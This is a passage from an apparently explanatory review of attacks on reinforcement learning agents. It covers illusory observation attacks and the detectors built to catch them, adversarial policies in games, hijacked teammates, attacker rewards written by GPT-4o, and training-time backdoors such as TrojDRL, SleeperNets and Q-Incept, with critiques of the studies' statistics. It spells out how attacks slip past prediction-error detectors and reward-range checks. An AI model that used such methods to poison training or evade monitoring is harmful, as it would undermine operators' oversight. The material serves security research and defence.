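Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the attacks on 200 episodes for each of five random seeds, using the detector described earlier, which has a 3% false positive rate. The table gives the victim's average reward, with the detection rate in brackets. The trained adversary and the illusory attack both had a perturbation budget of 0.2.

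| Task | No attack | Trained adversary | Illusory attack | Invented episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The illusory attack did less damage than the trained adversary in every task, but the difference was negligible in CartPole. The invented episode did little damage in Hopper. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the robot moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes, which would make it similar to the victim in the maze.

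They also adjusted each attack's score for detection by counting the damage in a detected episode as zero. The next table shows the adjusted scores, calculated from the rewards above and those for a budget of 0.05. Damage is the drop in the victim's reward divided by the drop that the trained adversary caused with a budget of 0.2, averaged over the four tasks.

| Attack | Budget | Damage | Damage after adjustment |
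|---|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | 0.05 | 74% | 9% |
| Trained adversary | 0.2 | 100% | 1% |
| Illusory attack | 0.05 | 59% | 59% |
| Illusory attack | 0.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Invented episode | 1 | 64% | 63% |

Counting the damage from detected attacks as zero favors the defender. Under the trained adversary, the CartPole pole fell after about nine steps, or less than a fifth of a second. An alarm in that time might help an investigator but would probably come too late to keep the pole from falling.

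The choice of detector also favours the illusory attack. The detector flags observations that a model of the environment failed to predict, which is almost exactly what the attack was trained to avoid. Low detection rates are therefore expected, and a different kind of test might do better. In CartPole, for example, an episode normally lasts 500 steps and ends early only if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track. An invented episode ended after about 30 steps, while the false observations still showed the pole upright. An episode that stopped for no visible reason would give a defender strong evidence of an attack, even though every observation in it was normal.

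### Smoothing and adversarial training

A defender could also try to make the victim less sensitive to false observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested two common methods, randomised smoothing and adversarial training. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to each observation, which can drown out a carefully computed perturbation. Adversarial training here means training the victim and adversary in alternation, as described earlier.

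The table uses the paper's own damage score, which has a slightly different scale from the one above. A higher score means more harm to the victim. The minimum-norm attack, an older method that works only when the victim chooses from a short list of actions, was tested only in CartPole.

| Attack | Budget | No defence | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | 0.05 | 85% | 50% | 75% |
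| Trained adversary | 0.2 | 87% | 72% | 79% |
| Minimum-norm attack | 0.05 | 3% | 64% | not tested |
| Minimum-norm attack | 0.2 | 97% | 97% | not tested |

Smoothing helped against the trained adversary, mainly at the small budget. Against the small minimum-norm attack, it made the victim lose much more reward. The paper describes the change in score from 3% to 64% as a 61% gain, but a higher score means more lost reward. This is probably because the attack was almost harmless on its own, while the added noise made the pole hard to balance.

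Illusory attacks remained fairly effective against both smoothing and adversarial training. In an earlier version of the paper, smoothing lowered the illusory attack's score from 71% to 50% at the small budget and from 67% to 59% at the large one. Adversarial training only lowered the large-budget score to 65%. Training the victim against an illusory attacker instead of an ordinary one gave 64%, so adversarial training doesn't seem to fail because it uses the wrong kind of attacker.

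Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that if a victim knew the attacker's exact strategy, its task would be an ordinary problem of acting with incomplete information. The victim could then in principle learn the best response. But an attacker with a long memory can make the problem too large to solve, and a real victim wouldn't know the strategy anyway.

### What the human study can show

The data from the study of university students described earlier are too weak to support Franzmeyer and colleagues' conclusion that the students were unable to tell the illusory videos from the clean ones. They base this conclusion on a statistical test that found no significant difference between the two.

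Each student judged six clean and six illusory videos for each of two tasks. The published percentages fit 54 judgements per task and type of video, which would mean nine students rather than the ten reported. With 108 judgements per type of video across both tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in alarm rate runs from about 14 percentage points lower on illusory videos to about 11 points higher. The interval should probably be wider, because judgements by the same person aren't independent. The students may well have had some ability to spot the attack, but too little for a study of this size to detect.

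The results also differed between the two tasks. In Pendulum, students marked 37% of illusory videos and 31.5% of clean ones, while in CartPole they marked 28% and 37%. Neither difference is significant, but the Pendulum clips were 100 frames long and the CartPole clips much shorter, and longer clips would be a better test of whether people notice something odd over time. For the Pendulum videos, the attacker was trained with an extra penalty on the largest single error, so the students saw a slightly different attack from the one used to test the detector.

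The task was possible for the students, who marked 96% of the Pendulum videos with the trained adversary and 67% of the CartPole ones.

### What the attacker has to know and control

The attacks in these experiments used the simulator's own transition rule. An attacker targeting a real robot would have to learn the robot's transition rule from data, and errors in the learned version would show up in the false observations. Whether a defender could detect those errors depends on who has the better model. The defender should have an advantage because they can collect as much data from the robot as they need.

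The attacker also needs broad control over the sensors. Inventing an episode means replacing every reading from start to finish. The illusory attack with a budget of 0.05 needs smaller changes, but it still has to keep positions, speeds and angles consistent with each other. If the attacker controls only some of the sensors, readings from the others may reveal the attack.

Perfect illusory attacks also depend on the victim's uncertainty. In the one-step example, the attacker can lie only because the victim doesn't know which state it will start in. If a task always started in the same known state and had no randomness, the victim could predict every observation, and an attack with ε = 0 couldn't change any of them. A defender might therefore get some protection by starting a robot from a fixed dock or by measuring its starting position with a separate instrument.

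A sensor that the attacker can't alter limits illusory attacks more directly. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this "reality feedback" and tested it in CartPole, where a perfect episode earns 500. The victim received true readings of the pole in one version and of the cart in the other.

| True readings | Ordinary victim | Victim trained against an illusory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 9.8 | 182 |
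| Cart | 8.8 | 15.5 |

The ordinary victim gained almost nothing from the true readings because it had not learned to rely on them more than on the false ones. Training the victim to rely on the true readings helped much more when they described the pole than when they described the cart. A victim that receives the pole's true angle can keep the pole upright for a while even with a false cart position. A defender who can protect only one sensor should therefore choose the one that matters most to the task, then retrain the agent to rely on it.

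### Agents with a learned model of the world

Some agents learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions. DreamerV3, one of the best known, compresses each camera image into a short internal state that also includes information from earlier images. It learns to predict how that state will change and trains its policy on sequences generated from those predictions. Such an agent has much of what it needs to detect an impossible sequence, so it is a natural test for illusory attacks.

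*CIVA* compares six attacks on DreamerV3, including a simplified version of the illusory attack. The original attack trains over whole episodes, so it can accept a small loss now to lead the victim somewhere worse later. The simplified version optimises each frame separately, with a fixed penalty for straying from a predicted frame and no limit on divergence. Its printed formula would steer the victim towards better actions, but this is presumably a sign error, since the attack did lower the victim's reward.

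Before it begins, the paper's new attack, also called CIVA, computes 600 perturbations that each lower the victim's estimate of its future reward. Each perturbation has 12,288 numbers, one for every colour value in the image, but combinations of 32 basic patterns account for over 95% of the variation among the perturbations. During the attack, CIVA adjusts only the strengths of those 32 patterns. It mixes each new set of strengths with the previous one, in a ratio of one to three, so that the perturbation changes slowly.

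All the attacks could change each pixel by up to 24/255 and started after step 200 of an episode. The tasks were a simulated walking robot, Pong, and Crafter, a survival game that rewards achievements. Flicker is the average change in the perturbation from one frame to the next, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, simplified illusory | Reward, CIVA | Flicker, simplified illusory | Flicker, CIVA |
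|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 952 | 795 | 704 | 11.0 | 0.65 |
| Pong | 21 | 16 | 3 | 9.6 | 0.39 |
| Crafter | 10.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 20.0 | 0.27 |

CIVA did the most damage in the first two tasks. In Crafter, it tied for the most with an attack that lays a fixed pattern over every frame. Much of CIVA's success comes from the choice of patterns. The full attack cut the walker's reward by 26%, while using 32 random patterns cut it by only 7%. Without the smoothing, the reward fell by 27%, so the slower changes barely weakened the attack.

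Some of the percentages in the paper make these results look more dramatic than they are. The paper reports an 86% drop in Pong, but Pong scores go down to −21, so the attack took away 18 of a possible 42 points and left the victim ahead. Each figure is supposed to be an average over five episodes, yet the averages for all six attacks on Pong are whole numbers. The five games may have been almost identical, in which case they give much less evidence than five independent games would.

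The comparison also doesn't show that illusory attacks work badly on these agents, because the version tested lacks the features that made the original hard to detect. Low flicker is a poor substitute for a detection test. A perfect illusory attack could score badly on flicker, because the difference between the real and false images keeps changing as the invented episode drifts away from the real one. A fixed pattern scores zero, the best possible score, even if anyone looking at the screen would see it. *CIVA* reports no detector results, and a defender who worked out the same 32 patterns might be able to watch for them.

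*ARB4WM* tests four agents related to DreamerV3 on 20 robot tasks. Attacks on an agent's value estimates or internal state could do as much damage as attacks directly on its actions. Early and frequent perturbations were especially harmful, so false information may well persist in the agent's memory. Compressing, smoothing or adding noise to the images gave limited protection once the attacker accounted for the defence.

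One of the benchmark's attacks is nearly the opposite of an illusory attack. At each step, the agent computes two estimates of its internal state, one predicted from the past and one that also uses the new image. The attack maximises the KL divergence between them, so that the new image conflicts as much as possible with the agent's prediction, whereas an illusory attacker would try to keep this divergence low. Since the agent already computes both estimates, a defender could monitor the divergence with little extra computation and should find this attack easy to spot.

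## Attacks through the behaviour of another agent

An attacker with an adversarial policy doesn't need access to the victim's sensors, because those sensors already pick up what the attacker's own agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, compare this with financial trading, where a trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data but can't alter anyone else's orders. Similarly, a driver can steer into view of a self-driving car's camera but can't remove a building from the image.

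Every observation in such an attack is accurate and obeys the environment's dynamics, so a detector that looks for impossible transitions will not detect it. To judge whether the other agent is behaving strangely, the defender needs a model of how other agents normally behave. Such a model is harder to learn than a model of the physics, because a harmless new agent may also behave in ways the defender has never seen.

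### Training against a frozen victim

Gleave and colleagues assume that the victim's policy no longer changes. This is realistic for safety-critical systems, which engineers usually test and then freeze. As with observation attacks, a fixed victim is part of the attacker's environment. If the victim's policy is π_v, the attacker's transition rule is

p_α(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π_v(b|s) p(s′|s,a,b)

where a is the attacker's action and b is the victim's. The attacker doesn't need to know π_v, because reinforcement learning needs only samples of what happens:

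1. Freeze the victim and start the attacker's agent with a random policy.
2. Let the two play, and record what the attacker's agent observes and does.
3. At the end of each game, give the agent a positive reward if the victim lost and a negative one otherwise.
4. Update the agent's policy with PPO and play again.

Suppose, for example, that a frozen victim in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. It breaks even against a copy of itself, so its bias may go unnoticed. An attacker trained with this loop would learn to play paper every time, winning 40% of rounds and losing 30%. The only policy without such a weakness plays each move a third of the time. Two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing policy alone. Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, against current or earlier copies of themselves,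 but this doesn't guarantee that they reach an equilibrium.

The attacker needs much less training than the victim. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Their victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps.

### Opponents that win without standing up

The victims were simulated robots from the public collection that the EDGE and StateMask experiments also used. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the trained blocker never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of 1,000 games, compared with 47% for an ordinary one.

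Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner lost simply because it was unprepared for a strange opponent. They tried a blocker that moved at random and one that went limp, and both won less than 1% of games, so the adversarial blocker's exact posture must matter. But in Kick-And-Defend, random and limp opponents won up to half of their games, so strangeness alone was a serious problem for some victims there.

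They then tested whether the blocker was winning by affecting what the runner saw. They replaced the same runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical one, so it could no longer see what the blocker was doing.

| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

A runner does worse against an ordinary blocker when it can't see the blocker. But the adversarial blocker almost never beats a runner that can't see it, so it must win by confusing the runner rather than by blocking its path.

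The attack was less reliable in a sumo game between two humanoids, where a player that falls over loses. The attacker couldn't lie down, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule in the attacker's favour, so that a player that fell before its opponent touched it lost instead of getting a draw.

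The attack worked much less well when the sumo players had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what the victim observes. The victim sees 24 numbers for the joints of a humanoid opponent and 15 for those of a four-legged opponent. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

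The 86% in You-Shall-Not-Pass comes from the best of five trained attackers. Wu and colleagues measured about 50% for the same method in their saliency experiments, and Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, measured 51%. A real attacker could train several times and keep the best result, so 86% is a fair estimate of the threat, though not of the result of a typical training run.

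### Abnormal activity inside the victim

An attack may be detectable in the activations of a victim's network even when it isn't in the victim's observations. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of the network's 128 hidden units, the numbers it computes between observation and action, over 20,000 steps against one ordinary opponent. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to these activations. The model describes data as a mix of bell-shaped clusters, 20 in this case, and calculates how likely any new point is.

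Activations were least likely in games against the adversarial policy, slightly less likely than against a random opponent. Against other ordinary opponents, they were almost as likely as in new games against the opponent the model was fitted to, except in humanoid sumo. In that game, activations against other ordinary opponents were as unlikely as those against a random opponent.

A defender could build a detector from this. The defender owns the victim, so it can easily read the victim's activations, and fitting the model requires no examples of attacks. A CUSUM test could add up how unlikely the activations are over a game. The sumo result suggests that such a detector would raise many false alarms about unfamiliar opponents that aren't attacking, unless the defender fitted it to a wide range of opponents. Gleave and colleagues didn't set an alarm threshold or measure a false positive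 rate. They also didn't test an attacker that tries to keep the victim's activations normal. A black-box attacker could attempt this by practising on a substitute for the victim.

The false positive rate a defender can accept depends on how they respond to an alarm. Suppose the runner's defender responds by hiding the blocker from the runner for the whole game. Going by the table, this saves 85 games in 100 against the adversarial blocker and loses an extra 31 in 100 against an ordinary one. Hiding the blocker is worthwhile only if the alarm has at least a 27% chance of being real. If one blocker in 100 is adversarial, a detector that catches 90% of them needs a false positive rate below about 2.5% to meet that threshold.

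Gleave and colleagues also retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker. This cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against an ordinary blocker. Retraining against both kinds of blocker mostly avoided this, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New adversarial blockers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had. They won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, so the retraining seems to have removed the runner's confusion but left it vulnerable to physical obstruction.

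### Does a foolish strategy count as covert?

The best-known adversarial policies play the board game Go. In 2023, Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays better than human champions. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attackers won more than 77% of their games against such programs but lost to ordinary amateurs. An untrained attacker would never beat a superhuman program, so it would get no reward to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against a series of different versions of the victim, which requires access to those versions.

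Whether such an attack is covert depends on the observer. An automatic check of the data would find nothing wrong, because the moves are legal and the record of the game is accurate. A person would notice the odd moves but would probably attribute them to incompetence, at least until the victim starts to lose.

The result of the game reveals the attack. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, blockers that go limp or move at random win less than 1% of games, while the adversarial blocker wins 86% without standing up. If a defender knows that the blocker is either harmlessly broken or adversarial, one loss by the victim multiplies the odds of an attack by at least 86, and two losses multiply them by more than 7,000. This may not matter to an attacker who needs to win only once, but one who wants to keep winning on a games website would soon attract attention.

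A defender can also compare an opponent's results against different players. A player who beats the champion should normally beat an amateur too, but an adversarial policy may not, because it exploits one victim's weaknesses instead of playing well in general. A few games against a different program could therefore expose a suspicious opponent, provided that program doesn't share the victim's weaknesses.

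### Mostly normal behaviour

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, point out that a still image can be enough to expose an attacker like the fallen blocker. They also consider an attacker who has only partial control, such as a hijacker whose commands don't always get through. At each step, the hijacked agent follows its normal policy π̂ with probability 1 − ε and the attacker's policy π̃ with probability ε:

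π(a|s) = (1 − ε) π̂(a|s) + ε π̃(a|s)

This ε is an attack budget that limits how often the attacker is in control, not how large a change it makes. At ε = 1, the attack is the same as the one by Gleave and colleagues. An attacker with full control can also choose a smaller ε to look more normal.

Liu and colleagues prove that a small budget ε limits both the damage and the change in how often the game visits each state. If the victim's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, its value can fall by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, this limit is 20,000ε. Since no two values can differ by more than 100, the limit is informative only when ε is below 0.005. The limit on the change in state visits is informative only when ε is below about 0.01. Their experiments used budgets of 0.2 and above, where neither limit is informative.

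The limit on detectors described earlier leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the defender records everything that happens in a game. Whatever the attacker does, each normal action keeps at least 1 − ε of its usual probability, so the attack adds at most −log(1 − ε) nats of divergence per step. Over 100 steps, the maximum is about 1 nat for ε = 0.01, which guarantees the attacker some protection from detection, and about 36 nats for ε = 0.3, which guarantees almost none. The true divergence could be much smaller if the attacker's actions resemble normal ones, but the budget ε alone doesn't ensure this.

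Liu and colleagues tested the attack in RoboSumo, a wrestling game between many-legged robots. An attacker limited to ε = 0.2 changed the distribution of states much less than an unlimited attacker that won equally often. The unlimited attacker was presumably weaker than it could have been, because an attacker with a larger budget normally wins more games. Liu and colleagues measured stealth only by the distance between distributions and by showing animations, and did not run a detector.

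Liu and colleagues' defence trains the victim and attacker together, with a much higher learning rate for the attacker. The attacker then stays close to its best response to the victim, and the victim improves slowly against a nearly worst-case attacker. If both learn at the same speed, their policies can cycle instead of settling. Liu and colleagues prove that the slow victim approaches the most robust policy on average, but only for policies stored as a table of probabilities, not for neural networks.

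In the RoboSumo test, new attackers were trained against each fully trained victim. The table gives the attackers' scores. A tie counts as half a win, so 0.50 is an even match.

| Budget used to train the victim | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

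When the attacker acts normally 70% of the time, its score against an undefended victim falls from 0.90 to 0.59. The table also suggests that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget should prepare for a large one. A victim trained for a budget of 1.0 loses only 0.06 when the real budget is 0.3, but one trained for 0.3 loses 0.21 when the real budget is 1.0.

### A traitor in the team

An attacker can also take over one member of a cooperating team. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that controls one agent and can't see its teammates' networks, observations or rewards. During training, the attacker can see the full state of the environment and receives a reward for harming the team. Once deployed, it has only its own observations.

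The attacker needs a measure of how much it influences its teammates. A natural choice is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I = H(teammate's next action) − H(teammate's next action | attacker's action)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and both terms also take the current state and the teammates' current actions as given. The attacker can raise I without influencing anyone. If it moves in step with the team, its own action reveals what its teammates will do next, which shrinks the last term. Li and colleagues therefore drop that term. They also train a second agent to pick a harmful target action for each teammate, and reward the attacker when a model predicts that the teammate will move towards that action.

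This attack did more damage than any of four earlier methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In one StarCraft II battle, the attacker lured some of its teammates off course, so the team reached the enemy in two groups and scattered its fire over many targets. Li and colleagues then tested the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the hijacked robot drove away and the others gathered as usual, but under the new attack one of the others followed the hijacked robot.

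Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the team may fail just because it has lost a member. They found that making one member act at random also greatly increased a team's failure rate. This is a fair objection to treating all the damage as influence, but it doesn't explain why the new attack beat the earlier ones, which also took over a member, or why the robot was led astray. Li and colleagues didn't test detection, but an operator would easily notice a robot that failed to turn up at the meeting point.

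### Attackers with a limited view

Gleave and colleagues let their attacker see the whole game, whereas Ma and colleagues studied attackers whose view is limited by obstacles, short-range sensors or restricted areas. In Ma and colleagues' main task, the attacker controls a team of prey, and the victims are slower predators that have learned to hunt together. The attacker knows how many predators there are and can play against them repeatedly, but can't see their networks.

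The SUB-PLAY method trains a separate policy for each number of predators that a prey might see and switches between these policies during the game. This leaves some policies with too little data. If there are three predators and the prey sees each one 75% of the time, it sees all three in 42% of steps but none in only 1.6%. SUB-PLAY therefore shares experience between similar cases. Without sharing, the separate policies did worse than a single policy.

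The table gives the share of games in which the predators caught their prey, with two prey, three predators and the same 75% visibility.

| How the prey learned to move | Prey caught |
|---|---|
| Simple hand-written rule | 90% |
| Self-play against new predators | 92% |
| Training against the frozen predators | 78% |
| SUB-PLAY | 58% |

The prey mostly fled to the edge of the map at full speed. This seems to exploit the trained predators in particular rather than being good play in general, because it didn't help against predators that followed hand-written rules. Those predators caught the SUB-PLAY prey in 31% of games and the simple prey in 26%. The attack also worked when the prey couldn't see the predators at all, with a catch rate of 64%.

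Ma and colleagues tried to protect the predators by switching between several policies. If the attacker had trained against all of them, switching made almost no difference. If it had trained against only a third of them, the attack lost about 13% of its effect on average, though the results ranged from a loss of 43% to a gain of 10%. Regularly adding new policies would probably help more than rotating a fixed set. The attack was still effective after five rounds of retraining against it.

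Ma and colleagues say their attacker doesn't need stealth, and they didn't test a detector. But like Gleave and colleagues, they found that activations were clearly different under attack, in this case those of the predators. In a second task, the prey ignored food and hiding places that would normally benefit them, and a defender could also look for this behaviour.

### Attacks by bystanders

The attacker in the work by Peng and colleagues controls neutral agents that take no official part in the victim's task, such as other cars on the road. These agents see only part of the environment. The attacker can't see the victim's network or reward, but learns at the end of each episode whether the victim succeeded and what state it was in.

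Without the victim's reward, the attacker has to define failure for itself. Peng and colleagues use two signs of it, damage to the victim and delay to its task. Since the attacker learns the outcome only at the end, they train a recurrent network M to spread the final reward R over the steps of the episode. The network minimises

(R − Σₜ M(oₜ))²

where oₜ is what the neutral agents observe at step t. Its estimates then serve as step-by-step rewards. The table gives the victim's success rate in each task.

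| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one marine against another | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, eight marines on each side | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

These effects are large, but the experiments don't show how much of the damage comes from misleading the victim, since a neutral car can also block the road. Peng and colleagues didn't repeat the test in which the victim can't see the attacker, and their main results don't compare the attacker with untrained bystanders.

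They also tested two existing defences. CAMP, a defence against altered observations, left the victim with a success rate of 6% in the marine duel. PATROL, which trains a victim to be closer to an equilibrium, raised it to 82%, but the rate fell to 38% after the attacker retrained with a different number of agents. Retraining the victim against a fixed group of attackers raised its success rate under attack from 0% to 80% on one map, but lowered its success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

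Peng and colleagues describe their attack as hard to detect, but they didn't test it against a detector. They acknowledge that adding more neutral agents makes the attack stronger but easier to notice. An operator who watched only the victim's opponents would miss the attack, but tracking every nearby vehicle might reveal that the same few cars were always close by when something went wrong.

### Rewards written by a language model

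Most of these attackers need a person to design their reward. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to write the reward functions instead. It wrote four candidates at a time, and the researchers briefly trained an attacker with each. GPT-4o then evaluated the results and based the next four candidates on the best one. The process needed four rounds and 32 calls to the model. For humanoid sumo, the final reward included points for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, and it gave more weight to aggression as the attacker improved.

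The attacker then trains further with a focus on critical steps. To find them, the method learns where to replace the victim's actions with random ones, as StateMask does, but it looks for the steps where this does the most harm. Unlike the EDGE and StateMask experiments, those by Jiang and colleagues compared random actions at critical steps with the same number at random times. Across six tasks, random actions raised the victim's failure rate by 23 to 35 percentage points at critical steps and by 3 to 6 at random times.

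The table compares the success rates of three kinds of attacker. In the highway tasks, a victim car has to merge, exit or deal with a car cutting in.

| Task | Win-or-lose reward | Language-model reward | With focus on critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid sumo | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 68% | 87% | 91% |
| Highway merge | 33% | 53% | 60% |
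| Highway exit | 28% | 51% | 55% |
| Highway cut-in | 27% | 51% | 54% |

The language model's reward added 23 points on average. Focusing on critical steps added about five more, some of which may come from longer training. A hand-designed reward that also penalised the victim's success came within about 11 points of the language model's. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using a more detailed goal than winning or losing.

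The attacker can see the victim's observations and actions, but not its network. At critical steps, it earns an extra reward similar to the saliency-guided opponent's, which favours observations close to a model's predictions and victim actions far from them. A detector based on prediction errors in the observations might therefore miss this attacker more often than one that seeks only to win, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test this. The same reward might make the attack easier to detect if the defender also predicts the victim's actions.

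## Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor attacker plants a new weakness in the agent during training, rather than exploiting an existing one as an adversarial policy does. The agent behaves normally until it meets a trigger that only the attacker knows. Someone testing the agent before deployment would find the backdoor only by producing that trigger by chance, so running additional ordinary tests barely helps.

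Most papers judge a backdoor by two measures. Let π be a policy trained normally, π⁺ the backdoored policy, a⁺ the action the attacker wants, and δ(s) the state s with the trigger added.

- Attack success is the average of π⁺(a⁺|δ(s)) over all states, or how often the agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger.
- Attack stealth is high when the average of |V(s) under π⁺ − V(s) under π| is small in the environment without the trigger. In other words, the backdoored agent performs as well as a normal one.

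This definition of stealth is narrow, because a defender might still notice strange data during training or strange behaviour once the trigger appears. Papers therefore also report the poisoning rate β, the share of training steps that carry the trigger.

### From a patch to a sequence of moves

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) planted some of the first backdoors in reinforcement learning agents, using six Atari games. The trigger is a 3 × 3 patch in the corner of the latest frame. When the patch is present during training, the attacker changes the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it doesn't. A stronger version of the attack also overrides the agent's choice, forcing the target action on half of the poisoned steps and a different action on the rest.

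Penalising half of the poisoned steps matters because agents learn from an action's advantage, which is how much better it does than the average for that state. If every frame with a patch earned +1, the agent could learn that such frames are good whatever it does, and the target action would have no advantage. When +1 and −1 are equally common, the average is zero and the target action has a positive advantage. The attack needed as few as 20,000 poisoned steps out of 80 million, or 0.025%.

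An attacker can also trigger a backdoor without tampering with observations. In *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), the victim plays a two-player game and its opponent's actions are the trigger. According to *BAFFLE* (2022), Wang and colleagues planted the backdoor by imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy example behaviour, and the trigger is a sequence of legal moves. *BAFFLE* also describes a traffic version, in which a malicious car triggers the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down.

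The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17% to 37% across four games. The best adversarial blocker in You-Shall-Not-Pass did about as much damage without access to training. But an attacker with a backdoor can play normally until they choose to make the victim fail.

### Why fixed rewards are not enough

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that no fixed value of c works in every environment when an attacker rewards the agent +c for obeying the trigger and −c for ignoring it. This attack can fail in two ways.

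The first is that the agent may lose too much reward by obeying. Suppose the target action ends the episode, while any other action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.99, those later rewards add up to 99 after discounting. Obeying earns c and ignoring the trigger earns 99 − c, so the agent obeys only if c is above 49.5. For any c, there is an environment in which the later rewards are large enough that the agent ignores the trigger.

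The second is that a large c can spoil the agent's normal behaviour. Suppose two routes lead to a finish worth 1, and one is a step longer. The extra step has a probability β of showing the trigger, which pays c. The agent prefers the longer route whenever

βc > 1 − γ

With c = 50 and γ = 0.99, this happens at any poisoning rate above 0.02%. The agent then dawdles even without the trigger, which someone could notice. Raising c to solve the first problem therefore makes the second one worse.

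SleeperNets solves both by calculating a separate reward for each poisoned step. If the next state is s′, the reward is

r = 1 − γV(s′) if the agent takes the target action, and r = −γV(s′) if it does not

The subtracted term cancels the agent's expected future reward. Suppose the target action leads to a state worth 5 (4.95 after discounting) and the sensible action leads to one worth 20 (19.8 after discounting). The target action earns 1 − 4.95 now and 4.95 later, for a total of 1. The sensible action earns −19.8 now and 19.8 later, for a total of 0. An optimal learner therefore always takes the target action when the trigger is present, however harmful the consequences.

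The attacker also corrects the previous step's reward by adding γ times the difference between the state's value without the trigger and its value with it. Arriving in a triggered state is then worth exactly as much as arriving in the same state without the trigger. Every normal state keeps the value it has in the clean environment under every policy, so the best normal behaviour doesn't change.

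This guarantee applies to a learner that finds the optimal policy, which a neural network only approximates. The attacker also has to estimate the values. After an episode ends, SleeperNets estimates them from the rewards that followed and edits the stored record before the agent learns from it. This requires access to the computer running the training.

In six environments, including two Atari games, a driving task and Bitcoin trading, SleeperNets achieved 100% attack success and at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's return. Attack success for a version of TrojDRL that did not alter the agent's actions ranged from 57.2% to 99.8%. The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets, because Rathbun and colleagues chose its best result from more settings than they tried for its rivals. But in a highway-merging task, SleeperNets reached nearly 100% with smaller reward changes (c = 20) than TrojDRL,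 which reached 57% with c = 40. Rathbun and colleagues had switched off the term that cancels future rewards in that test, so the improvement must have come from the correction at the previous step or from editing complete episodes.

### Keeping rewards within their normal range

A reward of −19.8 is easy to spot in a game where rewards run from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) points out that a defender can flag any reward outside the environment's known range without false alarms. In the game Q*bert, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from −5 to +6. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which can disable these attacks by accident. In the example where the target action ends the episode, clipping leaves the target action worth 1 and any other action worth 99.

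Their attack, Q-Incept, changes the recorded actions as well:

1. The agent plays an episode normally.
2. The attacker uses a DQN trained on the agent's experience to find steps where the agent's action was much better or much worse than average.
3. The attacker adds the trigger to the stored observations at some of those steps. Where the action was good, the attacker replaces it in the record with the target action.
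4. The attacker sets the reward to the highest value seen so far for the target action and to the lowest for any other, then adjusts the previous reward within the same limits.

Suppose a car drove straight and stayed on the road. The altered record shows the trigger, a right turn and a good outcome, so the agent learns that turning right is safe when the trigger appears. In the example above, obeying the trigger is now worth 1 + 99 = 100, while ignoring it is worth 99.

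The table gives attack success when all three attacks had to keep rewards within the normal range. CAGE-2 is a simulation of defending a computer network.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
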